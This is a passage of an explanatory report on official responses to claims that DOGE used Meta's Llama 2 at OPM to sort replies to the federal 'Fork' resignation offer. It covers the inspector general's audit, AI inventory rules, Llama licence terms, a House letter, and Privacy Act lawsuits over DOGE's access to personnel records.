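The inspector general promised a final report, including a review of how OPM had shut down the system. In the flash report, the auditors had already questioned that process because OPM's written procedure for retiring systems was years out of date and they did not know whether Hogan meant to follow it. In November 2025 the inspector general's office was still reporting late answers and trouble arranging meetings for the audit, which it linked to staff cuts. OPM expected to lose about a third of its workforce by the end of that year, and the person who coordinated its responses to technology audits had left or moved to another job.

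The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) does not list the final report among those issued between October 2025 and March 2026. The office's *Audit of the Information Technology Security Controls* (2026), published that June, covers a different system, which handles freedom-of-information requests.

One of the flash report's six recommendations also remained open at the end of March 2026. The auditors had closed four because OPM had shut down the GWES. The other two were for OPM to cooperate better with audits and to find out whether the system held sensitive or classified information. The semiannual report does not identify which of the two was still open.

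## How OPM, Meta, Congress and the courts responded

As of December 2026, OPM, DOGE and Meta do not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied Wired's report. Mezha and ITC.ua attributed their accounts of Llama 2 to Wired, not to an official statement. This silence is weak evidence for or against the report, because agencies leave many press reports unanswered and a short retelling may omit that an organisation declined to comment.

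In October 2026 an OPM spokesperson declined to comment on a court ruling about DOGE's access to personnel databases, citing continuing litigation, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). The spokesperson's answer did not concern Llama 2 or the replies to the Fork offer.

### OPM's account of its own AI use

In September 2025 a reporter for Nextgov/FCW, a news site covering government technology, asked OPM's director, Scott Kupor, for his favourite use of AI at the agency. "We're barely doing anything," he said, according to Government Executive's *OPM adds OpenAI to its employees’ computers*. He was describing the agency a month after the GWES closed and seven months after the Fork offer ended, not responding to the Llama report. He became director after the replies came in, so his remark is consistent with DOGE having used a language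 model that winter.

OPM's employees already had Microsoft's Copilot chat tool and were about to get ChatGPT. Kupor described a future use of AI similar to the one Wired reported, saying that staff "do not need to hand read 40,000 comments" when the public comments on a proposed rule. He added that OPM would not have an AI bot that replaced people.

OPM's AI inventory ought to be a more systematic record. Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, requires agencies to list their uses of AI and publish the lists as far as practicable. OPM's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* describes the duty as covering "current and planned" uses that are neither classified nor sensitive. OPM publishes its complete inventory on the same page.

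Because of the timing, the lack of an inventory entry for sorting the replies would be almost no evidence against Wired's report, though an entry would strongly confirm it. Agencies prepared their 2024 lists before the Fork offer existed. By the time they prepared the 2025 lists, OPM had shut down the GWES, so the sorting was no longer a current or planned use. The White House budget office's reporting instructions have let agencies mark a use as "retired", but that label best suits a use listed one year and dropped by the next. OPM would have had a reasonable argument for omitting a tool that staff ran for about two weeks between inventories.

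### Why OPM did not need Meta's permission

Anyone who accepts Meta's licence terms can use, copy and modify Llama 2 free of charge, without negotiating a contract. The main exception is for companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model, which must ask Meta for a separate licence. Federal agencies are far below that threshold. ITC.ua reported that the model's openness let the government use it without Meta's consent.

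Meta asked people who downloaded Llama 2 from its site to fill in a form, but other sites also hosted the files. Even if Meta has a record of a download by someone at DOGE, the record would not show what that person did with the model.

The Llama 2 licence requires users to follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, which forbids illegal uses, including processing sensitive personal information without the rights and consents that the law requires. If DOGE had broken privacy law in handling the replies, it might also have broken Meta's terms. Because the model ran locally, Meta could hardly have enforced those terms unless someone else told it of the breach.

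The policy also banned military uses and espionage. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US agencies working on defence and national security, and for their contractors. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an early version of Llama, and Meta had called any such use unauthorized. ITC.ua's article on DOGE also mentions an "unauthorized" use, but that remark seems to concern the Chinese researchers. Meta's exception made little difference to OPM, a civilian agency, because sorting resignation emails is not a military use and the original licence already allowed it.

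The General Services Administration announced its own arrangement with Meta in September 2025 under OneGov, a programme for negotiating technology deals for the whole government. OpenAI had agreed under the same programme in August to offer ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, according to Government Executive. Llama had no price to negotiate, so the General Services Administration focused on checking that the models met federal requirements, which spared each agency from repeating the work.

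This arrangement came too late to cover DOGE's work on the Fork replies, so OPM would have had to do those checks itself in February 2025. Meta's licence determined whether OPM could copy the model, but only the government could decide whether it was safe to run on a computer holding employees' replies.

### The House members' letter

On 16 April 2025, 48 House Democrats wrote to Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2025). ITC.ua discussed their letter alongside the Llama report, but they had written it five weeks before Wired's article.

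The members did not mention Llama 2 or the Fork replies. They objected to the GSAi chatbot and to a Grok-2 assistant that a DOGE staff member had reportedly hosted on his own website. They also cited a report that DOGE had fed Department of Education data, including personal details of people who manage grants, into an AI system. On OPM, they wrote that DOGE had reportedly used AI to analyse the five-bullets emails. The NBC report republished by NBC Bay Area in February had described this only as a plan.

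The members asked Vought to end any use of AI that broke the law or lacked approval from FedRAMP (the government's security programme for cloud services) or an equivalent process. They also asked the administration not to use AI to decide whether to dismiss civil servants.

Some of the members' concerns don't fit a locally run model well. FedRAMP approves cloud services, not models running on a workstation. The members also feared that AI companies would keep the government's prompts and train new models on them, but that would not happen if the text stayed on an OPM computer.

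The members' point about testing applies more directly, because a March 2024 budget-office memorandum, still in force during the Fork offer, had told agencies to develop tests and guidelines before using AI, to keep it from compromising privacy or cybersecurity. The administration replaced the memorandum on 3 April 2025. The members noted that the new rules treat employment decisions about federal workers as a high-impact use of AI. Sorting the replies might qualify, depending on whether staff used the labels to process resignations or only to tally them.

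The members asked 11 questions and gave Vought nine days to answer. They wanted to know what AI software this administration had introduced, who could see the information staff entered into it, and how many employees AI had made or recommended employment decisions about. A full answer should have listed Llama 2 if DOGE had used it at OPM, unless an earlier administration had used it too. Vought does not appear to have answered publicly. The members were in the minority party and could not compel him to.

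### The lawsuit over the email system

Two anonymous federal employees sued OPM on 27 January 2025, the day before it sent the Fork offer. Five more later joined the case, *Doe v. Office of Personnel Management*. The plaintiffs argued that OPM should have completed and published a privacy impact assessment before collecting information through the GWES, and they asked Judge Randolph Moss in Washington to halt the system in the meantime.

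Moss refused the plaintiffs twice, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Does v. Office of Personnel Management*. He denied their first request on 6 February, the day after OPM produced an assessment. The plaintiffs tried again, arguing that the assessment was inadequate and partly false. On 17 February, five days after OPM closed the Fork offer, Moss ruled that they lacked standing, meaning that they had not shown a concrete injury that a court could remedy. He considered the risk of a future data breach too speculative and did not regard government email addresses as highly sensitive.

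The plaintiffs then asked to represent everyone in the executive branch whose details were in the system, a group they said numbered more than 2.4 million. Moss never ruled on that request. On 22 December 2025 he dismissed their claims because they lacked standing, which left his court without jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawsuit Over OPM’s Use of Mass Email System Dismissed* (2025). He also refused to penalise the government over the accuracy of its first assessment.

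The content of the replies contributed to the dismissal. MLex's *US OPM wins dismissal of employees' claims over unsecured data collection* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had not said they sent any sensitive information in response to an email from the system. An employee who lost months of paid leave because a program missed their acceptance would have had a much more concrete injury, but they would still have needed evidence that the program, rather than an agency's later decision, caused the loss.

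Because Moss dismissed the case on standing, he did not decide whether OPM had handled the replies lawfully. He entered final judgment on 15 January 2026. On 28 February the plaintiffs asked him to reconsider and to accept a revised complaint. Both sides had filed their arguments by 25 March, but the Clearinghouse's copy of the docket showed no decision as of 24 June.

### The lawsuit over DOGE's access to personnel records

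Federal workers had more success in New York, in a case about OPM's personnel databases. Two unions, AFGE and one representing administrative law judges, joined three current or former employees in suing OPM, the US DOGE Service and Musk on 11 February 2025. They relied on the Privacy Act of 1974, which requires agencies to protect the records they hold and generally forbids them to disclose a person's records without consent. One exception lets an agency share records with its own employees who need them for their work.

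Denise Cote, the federal judge in Manhattan who heard the case, wrote in her 9 June *Opinion and Order* (2025) that OPM had given 17 people working on DOGE's agenda administrative access, which can include the ability to edit or delete data. Between them, DOGE staff and OPM's new leaders could enter at least 14 systems, most of which contained personal information such as Social Security numbers or health details.

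The government argued that OPM had disclosed records only to the four people who had logged in. Cote held that giving someone access is a disclosure even if the person never uses it. The government also argued that DOGE staff needed access to modernise OPM's technology. But when OPM's acting director, Charles Ezell, requested access for three of them in January, he wrote that there were no "immediate plans to change anything". Hogan wrote in February that they had "never needed access" to two of the main databases. Cote concluded that the plaintiffs would probably win, and on 20 June she issued a preliminary injunction restricting DOGE's access while the case continued.

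Higher courts were less receptive to similar claims. A federal appeals court had suspended a Maryland judge's injunction against OPM in April 2025, and in June the Supreme Court suspended an injunction that limited DOGE's access to Social Security records.

Cote cited the GWES mailing list, which career staff had extracted from the personnel databases, as an example of DOGE staff receiving records without logging in themselves.

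The plaintiffs submitted a Wired article dated 22 May 2025 as background on how OPM had used the email system. Cote did not give its title, but it may have been Wired's report on Llama 2, since the date fits. She generally refused to treat news reports as proof of what they described, but made an exception for the use of the email system because the government had not specifically objected and the facts were not in dispute. She did not find that DOGE had used Llama 2. Her account of the system covers the test messages, the Fork offer and the five-bullets emails, but not how anyone sorted the replies.

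On 20 October 2026 Cote ruled for the workers without a trial. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026) reports that Cote found OPM had broken both the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure and its requirement to protect records. Trujillo is a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the plaintiffs. According to The Dispute Index, the government defeated one claim, that DOGE itself had acted beyond its legal powers.

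The government had argued that the case no longer mattered, because the remaining DOGE staff had lost their access and DOGE's temporary organisation had expired in July 2026. Cote replied that the expiry "narrows, but does not eliminate" the circumstances in which the same thing could happen again, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). She had rejected a similar argument in an earlier ruling. In that ruling she also denied AFGE's request for further discovery, the process for obtaining evidence from an opponent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. That removed one way the case might have revealed more about DOGE's work at OPM.

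The accounts of the October ruling describe no decision on AI analysis of the replies. The ruling also doesn't imply that any DOGE staff who read the replies broke the law, since employees had deliberately sent them to OPM and somebody had to process the resignations. But if the Privacy Act covered the replies, a court would probably ask, as Cote did about the databases, whether each person with access really worked for OPM and needed the records for that job.

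Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. The workers want the court to order the deletion of any extracted data, and AFGE asked in April 2026 for an account of what OPM had disclosed. In July the government replied that OPM had found no evidence that anyone had extracted the plaintiffs' data or shared it improperly. AFGE had already argued that OPM chose not to investigate whether records had left its systems. A full account could identify which DOGE staff received the GWES mailing list, but it might not cover employees' replies.
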